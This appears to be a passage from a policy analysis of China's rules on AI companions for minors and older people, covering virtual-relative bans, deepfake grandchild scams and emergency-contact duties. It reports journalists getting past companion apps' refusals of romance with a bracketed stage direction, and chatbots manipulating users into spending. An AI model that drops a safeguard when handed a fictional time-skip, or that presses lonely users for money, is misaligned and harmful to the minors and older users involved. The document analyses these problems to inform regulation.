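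An AI character who plays Little Red Riding Hood's grandmother and tells a six-year-old boy about the wolf is a relative only within the story. If she calls the boy her grandson, remembers what he did at kindergarten and asks him to come back tomorrow, she has become his virtual relative. The final rules encourage "child-appropriate care" as a use of human-like AI, so companies have a reason to build something close to a virtual grandmother.

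Chinese forms of address make the line harder to detect. Children commonly call an unrelated old woman "grandma" and an older boy "brother", so a filter for family words would also catch ordinary politeness. This may partly explain why, in Southern Metropolis Daily's test, the apps Yuni Neko and Youguang refused to act as a reporter's parent but immediately agreed to be an older brother or sister, even though siblings are also relatives. The characters then went on talking as family members.

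A relationship can also change during a conversation. Some apps turned down a request for romance because the user was too young or the two had only just met. When the reporters then typed a stage direction in brackets saying that time had passed and the two had fallen for each other, several apps continued as lovers. On Zhumengdao, a character called the "praise simulator" hesitated, then agreed to be the user's partner and demanded a promise never to like anyone else. Two days later, Beijing Daily listed the same character among the few that Zhumengdao kept open to children aged 9 to 15. A provider that checks only single messages will miss such cases. To catch them, it would have to follow how the relationship develops, which again means monitoring what children confide.

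### The case for a ban instead of consent

Geopolitechs called the ban on virtual intimate relationships arguably the sharpest red line in the final rules, because it restricts a type of product and does not rely only on parents or warnings. The CAC did not publish a full argument for it. Supporters' reasons suggest one with four premises:

1. Virtual partners and relatives harm minors more than other human-like services do.
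2. Parents cannot judge or limit this harm well enough for their consent to protect a child.
3. A ban protects more minors than a consent rule would.
4. The protection is worth more than what minors lose.

The state-media commentary *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务* (2026) argued that a virtual partner who answers every need keeps minors in a comfort zone, takes time from their studies and leaves them helpless when a real relationship goes wrong. Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted in Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026), also feared that users would lose the ability to resolve emotional conflicts. These harms are plausible, but the studies of dependence do not single out these roles.

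Sexual content is a better reason to treat virtual partners differently from virtual relatives. The AI company MiniMax withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores in 2023 over pornographic content, and its product manager said that 80% of users would have suggestive or explicit conversations with their companions, according to Sixth Tone. The rules prohibit pornography anyway, but a company that gives a 13-year-old an AI boyfriend has to keep flirting from becoming sexual in every conversation. Virtual relatives don't raise this problem, so the ban on them rests mainly on the less certain evidence about dependence.

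The doubts about parental consent are more convincing. A parent consents once, before the relationship exists, but the harm may build up over months. Children who get on badly with their parents are also more likely to prefer AI to people, and those parents may be poorly placed to notice a problem. Still, some parents know their children well. A mother might reasonably let her bereaved 17-year-old talk to a simulation of his father for a few weeks under a therapist's supervision, but the final rules make no exception for therapy. Chinese law also lets parents consent to a 16-year-old livestreaming to strangers, which doesn't seem much safer.

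It is much less clear that a ban protects more minors than a consent rule does. Both depend on age checks, and a child with an adult's identity number escapes both. Under a consent rule, a girl whose father agrees can keep her companion and stay in minor mode, with time limits and alerts. A ban gives her a reason to borrow his identity number, and the provider will then treat her as an adult. Zhou Qi's four accounts show how easily this can happen.

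However, a ban is easier to enforce against companies than a consent requirement. An inspector can open the minor mode and ask a character to be her boyfriend, as the newspaper's reporters did, whereas checking consent would require records from every family. A ban also gives companies less reason to advertise virtual boyfriends to teenagers. This seems to me a better argument for the ban than expecting children to obey it.

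In *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, the columnist Phoebe Zhang (2026) urged policymakers to look for ways to support people who seek social comfort. A boy who invented an AI brother because nobody at home listened to him still lives in that home after the app removes the brother. He may lose little from the ban because he can turn to an AI friend instead. But the friend is just as patient and available at three in the morning, so he may become equally dependent on it.

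Xin Yanyan defends the Chinese approach by arguing that users are vulnerable in artificial relationships and should not have to bear the risks of addiction and withdrawal alone. That is a good reason to overrule a 9-year-old but a weaker reason to overrule a 17-year-old, who will be free to choose any companion within a year. The CAC could have banned virtual partners and relatives for younger children and kept parental consent for 16- and 17-year-olds, as the law already does for livestreaming.

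## The ban on simulating an older person's relatives

The draft would have allowed a 15-year-old to have a virtual grandfather with a guardian's consent, but not a 75-year-old to have a virtual grandson, regardless of who consented. The final rules reverse this, prohibiting the virtual grandfather and allowing the virtual grandson.

### One sentence in Article 13

The second paragraph of the draft's Article 13 would bar providers from offering services that simulate an elderly user's relatives or "persons with specific relationships" (提供者不得提供模拟老年人用户亲属、特定关系人的服务).

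The CAC based the draft partly on the Civil Code, which counts spouses, blood relatives and in-laws as relatives, so the ban applies to a simulated husband as well as a simulated son. The CAC did not define "persons with specific relationships" (特定关系人). China's top court and prosecutors used the phrase in a 2007 opinion on bribery to mean an official's close relatives, lovers and others who share the official's interests. In Article 13 it presumably means people outside the family whom the user knows well, such as old friends or carers. It could also include the user's doctor or bank manager, whom a fraudster would have good reason to imitate.

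The sentence does not mention voices or faces, so a chatbot that only writes messages in a son's name would breach it. A provider can breach it without manipulating the user or intending to deceive anyone. There is no exception for consent, whether from the user or the person imitated.

Other articles of the draft already prohibited most of the conduct that would make a simulated relative dangerous. Article 7 banned the use of misleading information or "emotional traps" to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and Article 16 required providers to tell users they were talking to an AI. The ban therefore mattered most for services that disclosed they were AI and did not manipulate users, and for services whose manipulation would be hard for a regulator to prove.

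In Article 6, by contrast, the CAC encouraged companionship services for older people. It apparently did not object to older users talking to an AI every night and growing fond of it, as long as the AI did not play a relative. For example, a character that asked about a user's health would have been acceptable as a friend but not as a niece.

### Who could have had what

The draft would bar providers from selling an elderly widow a chatbot built from her late husband's messages and voice notes, even if he had recorded hours of material for it before he died. A younger widow could buy the same product. AFP's *Checking risks from AI avatars* describes Zhang Xinyu, who was depressed and lonely after her father died of cancer. She had Super Brain, a company in Nanjing, make an avatar of him, and said that talking to it left her "fully recharged". She was 47 when AFP interviewed her, so the draft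 would not have stopped her, but it would have if she had been 67.

It is less clear whether the ban applies when a daughter lets her father's AI assistant use her voice. If the assistant only reads out his medicine times, the draft probably does not cover it. If it calls him Dad and says it misses him, it is simulating his daughter, which the draft bans even with her permission.

The Chinese sentence leaves unclear whether the ban covers an invented character, such as a generic "granddaughter" based on nobody. "An elderly user's relatives" could mean only the user's real relatives, in which case a childless man could still have an invented granddaughter. It could also include any character who plays the part of a relative. The broader reading makes more sense if the CAC feared that family roles lower an older person's guard, because an invented granddaughter could have that effect too. The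 final ban for minors avoids this ambiguity by referring to "virtual relatives".

An alert 61-year-old who still runs her own business might want to rehearse a difficult conversation with a simulation of her son. If "elderly" starts at 60, the draft would have forbidden the provider to offer her this service, but a 59-year-old with early dementia could have used it.

In the best-known Chinese case, a family used a simulation of a dead man to hide his death from his mother. CGTN (2026) reported that the mother, an 80-year-old woman in Shandong with a heart condition, took video calls from the simulation and believed her only son was working in another province. He had died in a car accident more than a year before. His family had given photographs, video and recordings of him to Zhang Zewei, the founder of Super Brain, so that Zhang could recreate him on screen. The woman said she missed her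 son and asked when he was coming home. Zhang posted a video about the project in July 2023, and it spread again in April 2026, when a related hashtag drew more than 90 million views on the social media platform Weibo. Zhang said the woman had died by then.

The ban might not have applied to this case, although it seems made for it. By CGTN's account, Zhang played the son himself, supplying the personality and the conversation, while software gave him only the dead man's face and voice. City News Service's *In China, AI brings the dead 'back,' raises questions for the living* (2026) describes the figure on the screen as an AI reconstruction, and Yan, in *China family creates AI clone to comfort elderly mum*, wrote that the AI could chat with the mother. CGTN's account is more detailed and draws on Zhang's own video. If that account is right, the draft arguably did not cover the service at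 all.

The ban would have stopped companies from selling simulations of an older person's relatives but left families free to make their own. Lu's *China man uses deepfake technology to disguise himself as late father* describes a man surnamed Sun who imitated his dead father for his 91-year-old grandmother. The family had told her that her son was in hospital. Sun was not offering a service to the public, so he would not have been a provider under the draft.

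### The case for a ban

The CAC did not publish an argument for the ban, and the official commentary on the draft gave examples that mostly concern minors. A plausible argument would rest on four claims:

1. Older people trust a simulated relative more than they trust other AI characters.
2. A company can exploit this trust, or the simulation can displace real family relationships.
3. Telling users that the relative is an AI does not remove these dangers.
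4. A ban prevents more harm than it causes.

There is little direct evidence about how far people trust a simulated relative they know to be artificial, and none of the trials discussed earlier involved a simulated relative. The mother in Shandong trusted the figure on her screen, but she thought it was her son, so her case shows how well a deception can work. Zhang Xinyu's case is more relevant because she knew that her father's avatar was an AI. She still found it comforting, but she might not have trusted it enough to follow its advice about her savings.

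Lawyers at Han Kun argued that a realistic face and voice lead users to treat an AI as a specific person, such as a dead relative, which increases confusion and dependence. But they thought users often project more emotion onto text or voice alone, because they can imagine the rest. They cited no data for either effect.

Knowing the real person may also make users trust a simulation less. A widow knows how her husband joked, and a copy that gets this wrong may upset her or put her off. Morse, a researcher interviewed by Walsh (2023) for AFP, asked what would happen if such bots did things that "contaminate" the memory of the person they represent. Users can't compare an invented granddaughter with a real one, so they might trust her more easily than a copy of a real granddaughter.

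Companies as well as criminals could exploit simulated relatives. Huang (2026), in *The Appeal Mechanism, Ethical Dilemma and Value Guidance of AI Resurrection*, warned that companies could use bereaved people's emotional dependence to slip advertising into conversations. A simulated husband might remark that his widow looks tired and recommend a brand of vitamins. Huang gives no example of a company that has done this. Even without this ban, the draft would have prohibited the worst forms as attempts to induce unreasonable decisions. But a regulator may never find a mild recommendation from a trusted voice unreasonable enough to act on.

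A company can also profit from simulated relatives without advertising. If it runs the only simulation of a woman's husband, it can raise the price every year, and she cannot move the simulation to a competitor. The final rules let users copy their chat records, but not the model that produces the replies.

A simulation of a living relative may displace the real person. A father who gets a call every evening from a copy of his daughter may complain less about her absence, and she may then call less often. A simulation of a dead relative can't displace that person in this way, but the fear is that the user will never come to terms with the death.

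Huang wrote that dependence on a simulation could obstruct recovery and lead to prolonged grief disorder, a condition in which intense grief persists and interferes with ordinary life. Huang recommended using such simulations as a temporary aid to remembrance and keeping up contact with living friends and relatives. City News Service, however, reported that most families use their avatars only occasionally, on holidays, birthdays and anniversaries or when they suddenly miss the person. It also cited academic work suggesting that mourners often want controlled ways to revisit a relationship rather than leave it behind entirely. For them, using an avatar on the anniversary of a death may be little different from watching an old video.

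Neither account settles whether simulated relatives harm bereaved users. Huang's article is philosophical and includes no measurements of users' grief, and the report of occasional use appears in a profile of a company that sells avatars. The few customers most at risk, such as a widower who lives alone and can use a simulation of his wife whenever he likes, may also differ from the average customer. To find out, researchers would need to follow bereaved people with and without such a service for a year or more and measure their grief at intervals. Even a clear finding of harm would not justify a ban only for older people, since a widow of 40 can also struggle to accept a death.

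Labels that disclose the use of AI solve only part of the problem. Many attached users already know that they are talking to an AI. Zhang Xinyu did, and she told AFP that the love behind the simulated comfort was real. A person with dementia might read the label and forget it within minutes. But a label ends a deception if the user reads and understands it. The calls in Shandong worked only because the mother did not know that she was looking at a simulation, so a provider could not have offered them while complying with the duty to inform her.

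Deception is the strongest reason to restrict these services, and it applies mainly when families hide a death. The family in Shandong wanted to protect the mother from a shock, and her weak heart gave them a real reason to worry. But the deception also kept her from mourning her son and left her waiting for a visit that could not happen. Nobody could ask whether she wanted the calls without revealing that he had died. Families hid deaths from frail parents long before AI, but a simulated son on video can sustain the lie far longer than an excuse about a bad telephone line.

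The last claim, that a ban does more good than harm, is the hardest to support. Super Brain has made avatars for more than 1,000 families since 2023, usually for 1,000 to 10,000 yuan, according to City News Service. Zhang Zewei, who sells the avatars, said that some children had recovered from depression after talking to recreated parents, and that older people had taken comfort in believing that a lost child was still "out there". His stories are weak evidence of benefit because he has a financial interest, but the evidence that the product harms older users is no stronger.

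A ban would also have been easy to avoid. Online shops in China charge about 20 yuan to animate a photograph and 100 to add a cloned voice. A 45-year-old could order an avatar of her late father in her own name and let her mother use it. A ban would have kept large companies out of the market, but some of their customers would probably have turned to small shops with fewer safeguards.

A narrower rule could have prevented most of the harm while restricting older users less, by prohibiting simulations of relatives without the user's knowledge and agreement and barring simulated relatives from selling anything or asking for money. The widow could then have had her chatbot, but no company could have sold the Shandong family its calls. The main advantage of the draft's wording is that inspectors can recognise a simulated son more easily than subtle manipulation. That does not seem enough to justify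 denying the service to all older adults who knowingly choose it.

### What replaced the ban

Article 15 of the final rules replaces the ban with general duties towards older users. In Geopolitechs' translation, providers must strengthen guidance on healthy use, warn prominently of safety risks, respond promptly to questions and requests for help, and protect older people's legal rights.

A company could meet much of this with a clear help page and a staffed telephone line. Providers have to respond only when an older person asks for something, and someone who trusts a simulated grandson may see no reason to ask. Article 15 does not mention simulated relatives or say what a provider should warn about. However, Article 23 requires providers to include their protections for older people in their safety assessments, so a company with no such protections would at least have to disclose that to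 the regulator.

The rules for all users still apply. If a simulated grandson presses his grandmother to buy a subscription she cannot afford, the provider may breach the ban on emotional manipulation in Article 8. If he tells her that her real family does not care about her, the provider may breach the ban on inducing dependence that damages relationships. The regulator would have to examine what the character did, whereas under the draft it would only have had to show that the character was meant to be the user's relative.

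There seems to be no official explanation for dropping the ban. The newsletter Geopolitechs listed it among several rigid requirements that the CAC and its partners relaxed, and inferred from these changes that they were taking a more pragmatic approach. Economic Information Daily summarised the rules on the day they took effect and mentioned their support for companionship for older people, but not the missing ban. Neither publication quotes any public consultation comments on the ban.

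The CAC may have dropped the ban because it conflicted with the policy of promoting companionship for older people, since a family role is an obvious way to make a companion appealing. Article 6 of the final rules still encourages such services. The CAC may also have found the wording unworkable, because the draft set no age threshold and did not define "persons with specific relationships". Or it may have preferred to deal with copies of real people in separate rules, which it had published in draft a week earlier. Officials probably had not decided that simulated relatives were harmless, because the final rules ban them for minors.

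### The draft rules on digital humans

On 3 April 2026 the CAC published draft measures on "digital virtual humans". According to CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), the draft defines a digital human as a virtual figure that simulates human appearance and has features such as a voice, behaviour, a personality or the ability to interact. A computer or a real person may control the figure. The definition would therefore cover the calls in Shandong even if Zhang spoke every word himself.

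These rules would mainly protect the person whose likeness a company uses. *Draft rules to regulate digital human services* (Li, 2026) reported that companies would need explicit consent to make a digital human from someone's likeness, voice or other personal data. According to an earlier CGTN report (2026), people could withdraw their consent, and the company would then have to delete the data and deregister the digital human unless it had another legal basis for keeping them. A daughter who let a company simulate her for her father could therefore withdraw her consent, and he might lose a companion he had talked to every day for years.

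According to CGTN, one provision says that services should not infringe the privacy of the dead without their relatives' knowledge, which leaves it unclear whether the relatives must agree or only know. Cheng, in an article on AI "resurrection", explained that the Civil Code already lets close relatives seek remedies if someone uses a dead person's likeness without consent. In April 2024, the father of the late singer and actor Qiao Renliang publicly demanded the removal of AI videos, made without asking the family, in which his son appeared to say that he was "not really gone".

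This approach works well against strangers but poorly when the family orders the copy. Super Brain told AFP that it always gets consent from the dead person's relatives. In Shandong, the mother was one of her son's closest relatives, so she had as good a claim as anyone to object to the use of his face. The family could consent on his behalf only by hiding his death from her.

The draft measures would give her some protection. Li reported that digital humans would need a prominent label for as long as they are on screen. A family that wanted to hide a death could still cover the label or tell her that it meant something else. The minimum fine for a serious breach is 10,000 yuan, the price of one of Super Brain's more expensive avatars. CTILS gives the maximum as 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan if the breach endangers life and health with harmful consequences.

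The draft measures also leave gaps, because their definition of a digital human requires a human appearance. A chatbot that imitates a dead husband only in text would fall outside the definition, as would an assistant with a daughter's voice but no face. Guidelines from the Supreme People's Court in September 2026 partly fill the second gap. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that they prohibit using AI to make recognisable replicas of other people, including their voices, without consent.

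The table compares these texts. The middle column combines the final rules with existing law on likenesses.

| Service for an older user | December 2025 draft | Final rules and existing law | Digital human draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text chatbot of her late husband | Banned | Allowed if she knows it is an AI | Not covered |
| Voice assistant that acts as his living daughter | Banned | Allowed if the daughter consents and he knows it is an AI | Not covered without a visible figure |
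| Invented granddaughter | Unclear | Allowed if the user knows she is an AI | Covered if she has a visible figure, with a label |
| Video calls from a dead son, with AI doing the talking and the mother unaware | Banned | Prohibited, because the provider must tell her it is an AI | Prohibited without a label |
| The same calls, with a technician doing the talking | Probably not covered | Probably not covered by the final rules | Prohibited without a label |

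The digital human measures were still a draft in August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) recorded that the consultation closed on 6 May and listed the text as "processing consultation". On 5 August, Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, urged the authorities in a Yicai article to bring the measures into effect soon. Li's summary of the draft mentions a ban on virtual relatives and partners for minors, but no similar ban for older people.

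### Age or mental condition

Even with a label and the consent of the person copied, a provider doesn't know whether a particular user can cope with a simulated relative. The December 2025 draft used age to judge this, and the final rules still use age to decide which users are owed the extra duties in Article 15. 董 and 汪 wanted mental condition taken into account as well, and pointed out that legal capacity to make decisions already depends on both under the Civil Code.

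They also drew on foreign laws. Vietnam's AI law prohibits using AI to exploit the weaknesses of vulnerable groups, including children, older people and people without legal capacity, in ways that cause harm. The EU's AI Act also considers disability and social and economic circumstances. Under a rule against exploitation, the 61-year-old could rehearse with a simulation of her son, and the provider would be at fault only if it exploited a weakness.

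董 and 汪 proposed that the Chinese rules require providers to ask users with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems for a guardian's or emergency contact's details at registration. A new article would require providers to get a designated contact's consent before offering these users emotional companionship. They also wanted the rules to name services that simulate relatives, teachers, students or colleagues as a regulated type. The rules would therefore supervise simulated relatives for users of every age instead of banning them for older users.

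The consent requirement is hard to reconcile with another part of their proposal, under which the contact should receive warnings and help the user decide, but the arrangement should not restrict access. If a man with depression names his sister as his contact and she refuses, the provider has to turn him away. He would have a good reason to hide his depression, and the provider would know less about the people it most needs to protect.

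Their test would treat the 59-year-old with early dementia more sensibly than an age limit does, but it could miss the widow. Grief is not normally an illness, so she may have no diagnosis. She may also make sound decisions about everything else, yet be unable to refuse a request in her husband's voice. 董 and 汪's proposed questionnaire might identify her. A provider that offers copies of the dead could instead apply the same safeguard to every customer, such as a limit on daily use in the first months after a death. The provider would need to know the date of the death, but not the customer's age or medical history.

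## Scams on older people and the duty to alert an emergency contact

The draft's ban on simulated relatives would have stopped a company from selling an older woman a virtual grandson. It would have done almost nothing to stop a criminal from phoning her in her real grandson's voice, because he is not offering a service to the public; other laws apply to him. The draft's main contribution was to require providers to watch for users in danger, including of losing money, and to alert someone the user knows.

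### Calls in a grandchild's voice

In April 2025 a woman surnamed Ding in Huangshi, Hubei province, answered her landline and heard what sounded like her grandson crying. He said he had injured a classmate and needed 40,000 yuan to settle privately, according to *Grandparents top AI swindlers' list* (Cao, 2026). Ding gave 20,000 yuan in cash to a courier surnamed Wu. During the visit Wu called the "grandson" again so that she could hear him, Huanqiu's *“耳听为虚” AI拟声骗局已让多名老人上当受骗* reported. Two other grandmothers in the city lost 20,000 yuan each on the same day. Wu later repaid all three women and received a prison sentence of two years and one month.

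A court in Gaoyou, Jiangsu province, dealt with a similar case in 2026. According to 荔枝新闻's *AI变声装外孙上门取现骗老人5万，主犯获刑3年* (2026), the gang used AI to make a caller sound like the victim's grandson and sent someone to collect 50,000 yuan from the victim's home. The organiser, surnamed Peng, directed the scam remotely and received three years in prison. Under thresholds that China's top court, top prosecutors and police ministry set in 2016, telecom fraud of 30,000 yuan or more normally brings three to ten years, so Peng's sentence was at the bottom of the range.

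Police in Minhou, Fujian province, stopped another such fraud in time. A caller posing as the grandson of a woman surnamed Shao told her that the police were investigating him, that 60,000 yuan would settle the matter, and that she must tell nobody. She took a first 20,000 yuan to the bank. An officer alerted by the police anti-fraud platform met her at the door and helped her contact her daughter and her real grandson. She told the officer that the voice had sounded exactly like her grandson's, according to Fuzhou Daily's *“外孙”来电竟是AI模拟* (2026).

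Her certainty does not prove that the gang cloned the voice, and the article gives no technical evidence of cloning. Criminals ran this fraud long before the software existed. The Nebraska Department of Banking and Finance describes a version in which the caller asks "Hi Grandma, do you know who this is?" and the victim supplies the name. A crying voice on a landline is hard to recognise, and a frightened grandmother may hear the person she expects. The Gaoyou case is better evidence of AI, though software that only makes a man sound younger would also fit the description.

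Experiments suggest that a good voice clone would fool many people. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (Mai et al., 2023), 529 people listened to real and synthetic speech in English or Mandarin. They spotted 73% of the fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested clones of particular people. Participants thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

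These participants were listening to strangers. A grandmother knows her grandson's voice far better, which should help her recognize a fake. But the participants knew that some voices were fake, had nothing to lose and were not hearing a relative beg for help. Neither experiment measured how often a phone scam using a grandson's cloned voice would succeed.

Younger people fall for cloned voices too. A Hong Kong man lost HK$10 million, all his savings, to WhatsApp voice messages that matched his father's voice and manner of speaking, according to ChinaTechNews' *WhatsApp scam costs Hong Kong man $1.27 million* (2026). Experts recommended that families agree on a secret codeword. A codeword is free and doesn't depend on anyone's hearing, although a person with a poor memory may forget to ask for it.

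### Video suitors and characters that sell

Other frauds rely on affection instead of panic. In March 2025 the actor Jin Dong, who is popular with older women, said that videos using AI to put his face on someone else had badly deceived some of his viewers. Many newer accounts feature an invented man instead. 浙江法治报 (2026) described "AI tycoons", well-dressed men with grey hair who tell the viewer that they own several flats in Shanghai and lack only her. One such account had 156,000 followers, and a video in which its tycoon asked for birthday wishes drew 13,000 comments. Some women left their home addresses under the videos, hoping to meet him.

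For *“霸总”围猎中老年女性，人大代表急了* (2026), an investigation in 浙江老年报, a reporter posed as an older woman and asked for one tycoon's telephone number. A matchmaking company replied that she would first have to pay 980 yuan for membership. The reporters then made three ten-second tycoon videos of their own. Within 18 hours their new account had more than 500 followers, and women were sending private messages that gave their ages and birthdays. No one remarked on an error in one video, in which the tycoon was supposed to take a diamond ring out of its box but lifted only the diamond and left the band behind.

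Labels did little to help. 浙江法治报 found that some older fans believed the men were real even though the words "AI-generated content" appeared below the videos. Others may understand that the videos are artificial and not care. Yang, in *Chinese grandmas fall head over heels for 'AI grandsons' who cook dinners*, reported that grandmothers enjoyed videos of impossibly capable toddlers and were merely frustrated when relatives pointed out that the videos were artificial. There is nothing fraudulent about entertaining viewers with such videos, but it is fraud to charge them to meet a man who doesn't exist.

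Some tycoon accounts also have an AI chat function, which makes them similar to companion apps. One repeatedly asked a reporter whether she was home alone and had a boyfriend. Such a chatbot could collect information useful to a burglar or fraudster, or gradually lead up to a sales pitch. A companion app could similarly push users to spend money by having a character stay sad until it receives a gift. But the police and court cases described here did not involve companion apps, so the danger from lawful providers is still mostly a prediction.

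### How much fraud involves AI

China publishes detailed figures on telecom fraud but few on cases that involve AI. In the first half of 2026, police opened 15.6% fewer telecom fraud cases than a year earlier and personally talked 2.926 million people out of making payments or taking other risky steps, according to *开局起步“十五五”丨公安部：上半年刑事案件同比下降16.5%，电诈发案连续9个月同比下降* (袁, 2026). Cases had fallen year on year for nine months in a row. AI fraud could still have grown while the total fell.

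At the same press conference, Jiang Guoli, head of the police ministry's criminal investigation bureau, described criminals who use AI to pose as acquaintances or people in authority. He reported more than 170 cases of online rumours made with AI in six months, but Science and Technology Daily's account includes no figure from him for fraud.

An unsigned article on China.com, *普通人被AI诈骗的可能性* (2026), attributes a larger figure to the ministry, over 500 million yuan across more than 300 solved cases of AI face-swapping fraud. It does not link to the announcement, so the figure should be treated with caution. If it is right, the average case involved roughly 1.7 million yuan, more than eighty times what each grandmother in Huangshi lost. However, these cases probably include many wealthy victims or companies, and they involve faked faces rather than voices.

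Some of the largest frauds on older people do not need AI. In September 2026 police announced 257 arrests in a scheme that took in more than 6 billion yuan, mostly by persuading older people to join invented "national projects" such as "Elderly Care Action". The gang hired a technical team to build apps and recruited members online, according to 央视新闻's *涉案金额超60亿 公安机关打掉一跨国民族资产解冻类诈骗团伙* (2026). The report does not mention AI. A rule aimed only at AI simulations of relatives would not cover this kind of fraud.

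### The laws that reach the caller and the tool

Criminal law already covers scammers who pose as a grandson. The Huangshi court convicted the courier under the general fraud article, which applies whatever technology the gang uses. The Law on Combating Telecom and Online Fraud, in force since December 2022, punishes people who help with a fraud as well as those who run it. It also requires telephone companies, banks and internet services to look for signs of fraud. The police can have suspicious payments stopped and money frozen.

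The law also applies to people abroad who target victims in China, but a caller abroad is much harder to arrest than a courier who comes to the door in Huangshi. Jiang said that the great majority of scam centres were now outside the country. People's Daily reported that joint operations with seven countries, including Cambodia, Laos and Thailand, had brought back more than 20,000 suspects since the start of 2026.

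The police also try to interrupt frauds in progress. Their warning system looks for patterns such as repeated video calls from strangers and silent calls that may be used to record a voice. People can also upload a suspicious recording to the national anti-fraud app, which checks it for signs of AI. This may help someone who has received a voice message, but a woman who answers a landline call from a scammer imitating her crying grandson has no recording to upload and little time to think.

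The deep synthesis rules of January 2023 cover services that generate speech and the companies that supply the technology, as 解, 任 and 周 explained in their survey. If a tool can edit a person's face or voice, its provider must prompt the user to inform that person and get separate consent. But the provider only has to prompt, and a criminal will claim to have permission. The duty to register users under their real identities is more useful because it gives the police someone to look for. Neither requirement helps much when a gang runs freely available software on its own computer or uses a foreign tool.

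The Civil Code protects a person's voice in much the same way as a likeness. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan over an AI product made from her recordings without permission. Ding's grandson would have a similar claim if someone cloned his voice, but he would first have to identify who did it, so the right is much more useful against an identifiable company than against a gang.

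Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 require providers to add audible notices to synthetic speech and hidden marks to the file. A provider may leave out the audible notice at a user's request if it explains the user's responsibilities and keeps a record for at least six months. A fraudster can also cut the notice out, though the rules forbid this, and the hidden mark disappears when he plays the recording over the phone. Labels therefore work best on platforms that can read the file and show a warning, although viewers may ignore the warning, as the tycoons' fans did.

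Jiang said that the police were promoting a law on preventing cybercrime. Li reported that the CAC's draft rules on digital humans would also give the people who use these tools responsibilities similar to those of providers. That would make it easier to hold someone responsible for a tycoon account even if another company supplied the software.

### What the draft added on manipulation and fraud

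Article 7 of the draft prohibits "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions, false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour, and emotional manipulation that damages their dignity and mental health. The Chinese wording covers both providing and using a human-like AI service, so a scammer who used a companion app's character to deceive someone would have breached Article 7 as well as the criminal law.

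These prohibitions are most useful against conduct that falls short of fraud. Suppose a virtual friend tells a 70-year-old man that it will feel abandoned unless he renews his subscription. A fraud charge would probably fail, because nobody has lied about the price and he receives what he pays for. A regulator could still argue that the provider had set an emotional trap. The CAC did not define "unreasonable", which makes the term hard to apply. Paying 30 yuan a month for company may be sensible for a lonely man with a good pension, and paying 3,000 yuan probably isn't, but many cases will lie in between.

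Article 8 of the final rules still bans emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions, but only if it harms their lawful rights and interests. In Geopolitechs' translation, the ban applies only to providing services, and the separate ban on false promises is gone. A regulator would now have to treat a false promise as another means of inducing an unreasonable decision, or rely on consumer law.

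Article 8 of the draft requires providers to maintain a system against telecom and online fraud, among others, but the CAC did not describe it. A sensible version might block characters that ask for bank details, look for accounts that send many users the same investment story, and give users an easy way to report both. Article 23 would have required providers to restrict or cut off users who presented a major safety risk. That makes sense for scammers, but the wording could also cover a user at risk of suicide, who might suffer badly from losing the service.

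The final rules no longer list an anti-fraud system, which probably matters little because the 2022 fraud law already requires internet services to have internal controls against fraud. The final rules also tie the power to restrict functions to risks in the service instead of risks in the user.

| Fraud or sales method | Rules that fit it best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone call in a grandson's cloned voice | Criminal law and the 2022 fraud law; deep synthesis rules for the tool | The caller may be abroad and use software of his own |
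| Video of an invented suitor | Labelling rules; fraud law if someone takes money for a meeting | Viewers may not read or believe the label |
| AI chat on the suitor's account | Draft Articles 7 and 8; final Article 8 | The chat must count as emotional interaction, and in the final rules it must be continuous |
| Companion character that presses for purchases | Draft Article 7; final Article 8 | Neither text defines an unreasonable decision |

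### Who gets the call

Articles 11 and 13 depend on whether the provider discovers the danger, not on who causes it. Article 11 makes an emergency contact compulsory for older users at registration, while Article 13 only tells providers to "guide" them to name one. A provider could follow both by requiring a contact and explaining what it is for.

The draft sets a lower threshold for alerting an emergency contact when the user is older. If a user of any age shows a high-risk tendency that threatens life, health or property, the provider must send a prepared message of comfort, encourage the user to seek help and offer professional support. If the user explicitly proposes suicide or self-harm, a person must take over the conversation and the provider must try to reach the guardian or emergency contact. For an older user, the provider must alert the contact to any danger to life, health or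 property. The draft requires a contact only from minors and older people, so other adults in crisis might have none on file.

| | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Details at registration | Guardian or emergency contact for minors and older users | Necessary information such as age and a guardian or emergency contact, for all users |
| Danger to property | Alert to an older user's contact | Alert for a user of any age who faces or has suffered major loss |
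| Clear talk of suicide or self-harm | Human takeover, and contact with the guardian or emergency contact | Necessary help, and contact with the guardian or emergency contact |

The final rules extend the financial alert to all users but require it only for a "major" loss, a term they do not define. A loss of 20,000 yuan could be most of a rural pensioner's savings but minor for a business owner. To apply the term sensibly, a provider would need to know something about the user's finances, which users should hesitate to share with a companion app.

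The alert could work very well against scammers who pose as a grandson. The caller in Minhou told Shao to keep quiet, and a woman in her position might hide the call from her daughter but still tell her voice companion that she is frightened for her grandson. If the provider recognised the scam and alerted her real grandson as her emergency contact, he could end the fraud with one telephone call, and alerting her daughter would work nearly as well.

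An alert to the emergency contact would have to be quick. In Huangshi, Ding raised the money at once, so an alert the next morning would have been useless. The alert also works only if the victim talks to her AI companion before she hands over the money. The bank and the police are better placed to intervene when she goes to withdraw cash, but a companion may notice a slower fraud earlier, such as one involving a tycoon she mentions every evening for three weeks.

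Collecting emergency contacts creates another risk, because a gang could use a list of older people and their relatives' names and telephone numbers to make convincing calls. Police in Minhou said the fraudsters had combined the imitated voice with illegally obtained personal information. Providers should therefore store the contacts separately from the chats and let few employees see them. The draft requires encryption and access controls for interaction data, but its article on these measures doesn't explicitly mention the contact list.

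### When a person takes over the conversation

Human takeover was the most demanding of the emergency duties. Sofi (2026), in *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design*, put immediate human intervention among the draft's central requirements. Human takeover is appealing because a trained person can ask where the user is, judge whether a threat is immediate and stay until help arrives, whereas a language model may misread the situation or continue a role-play that romanticizes death.

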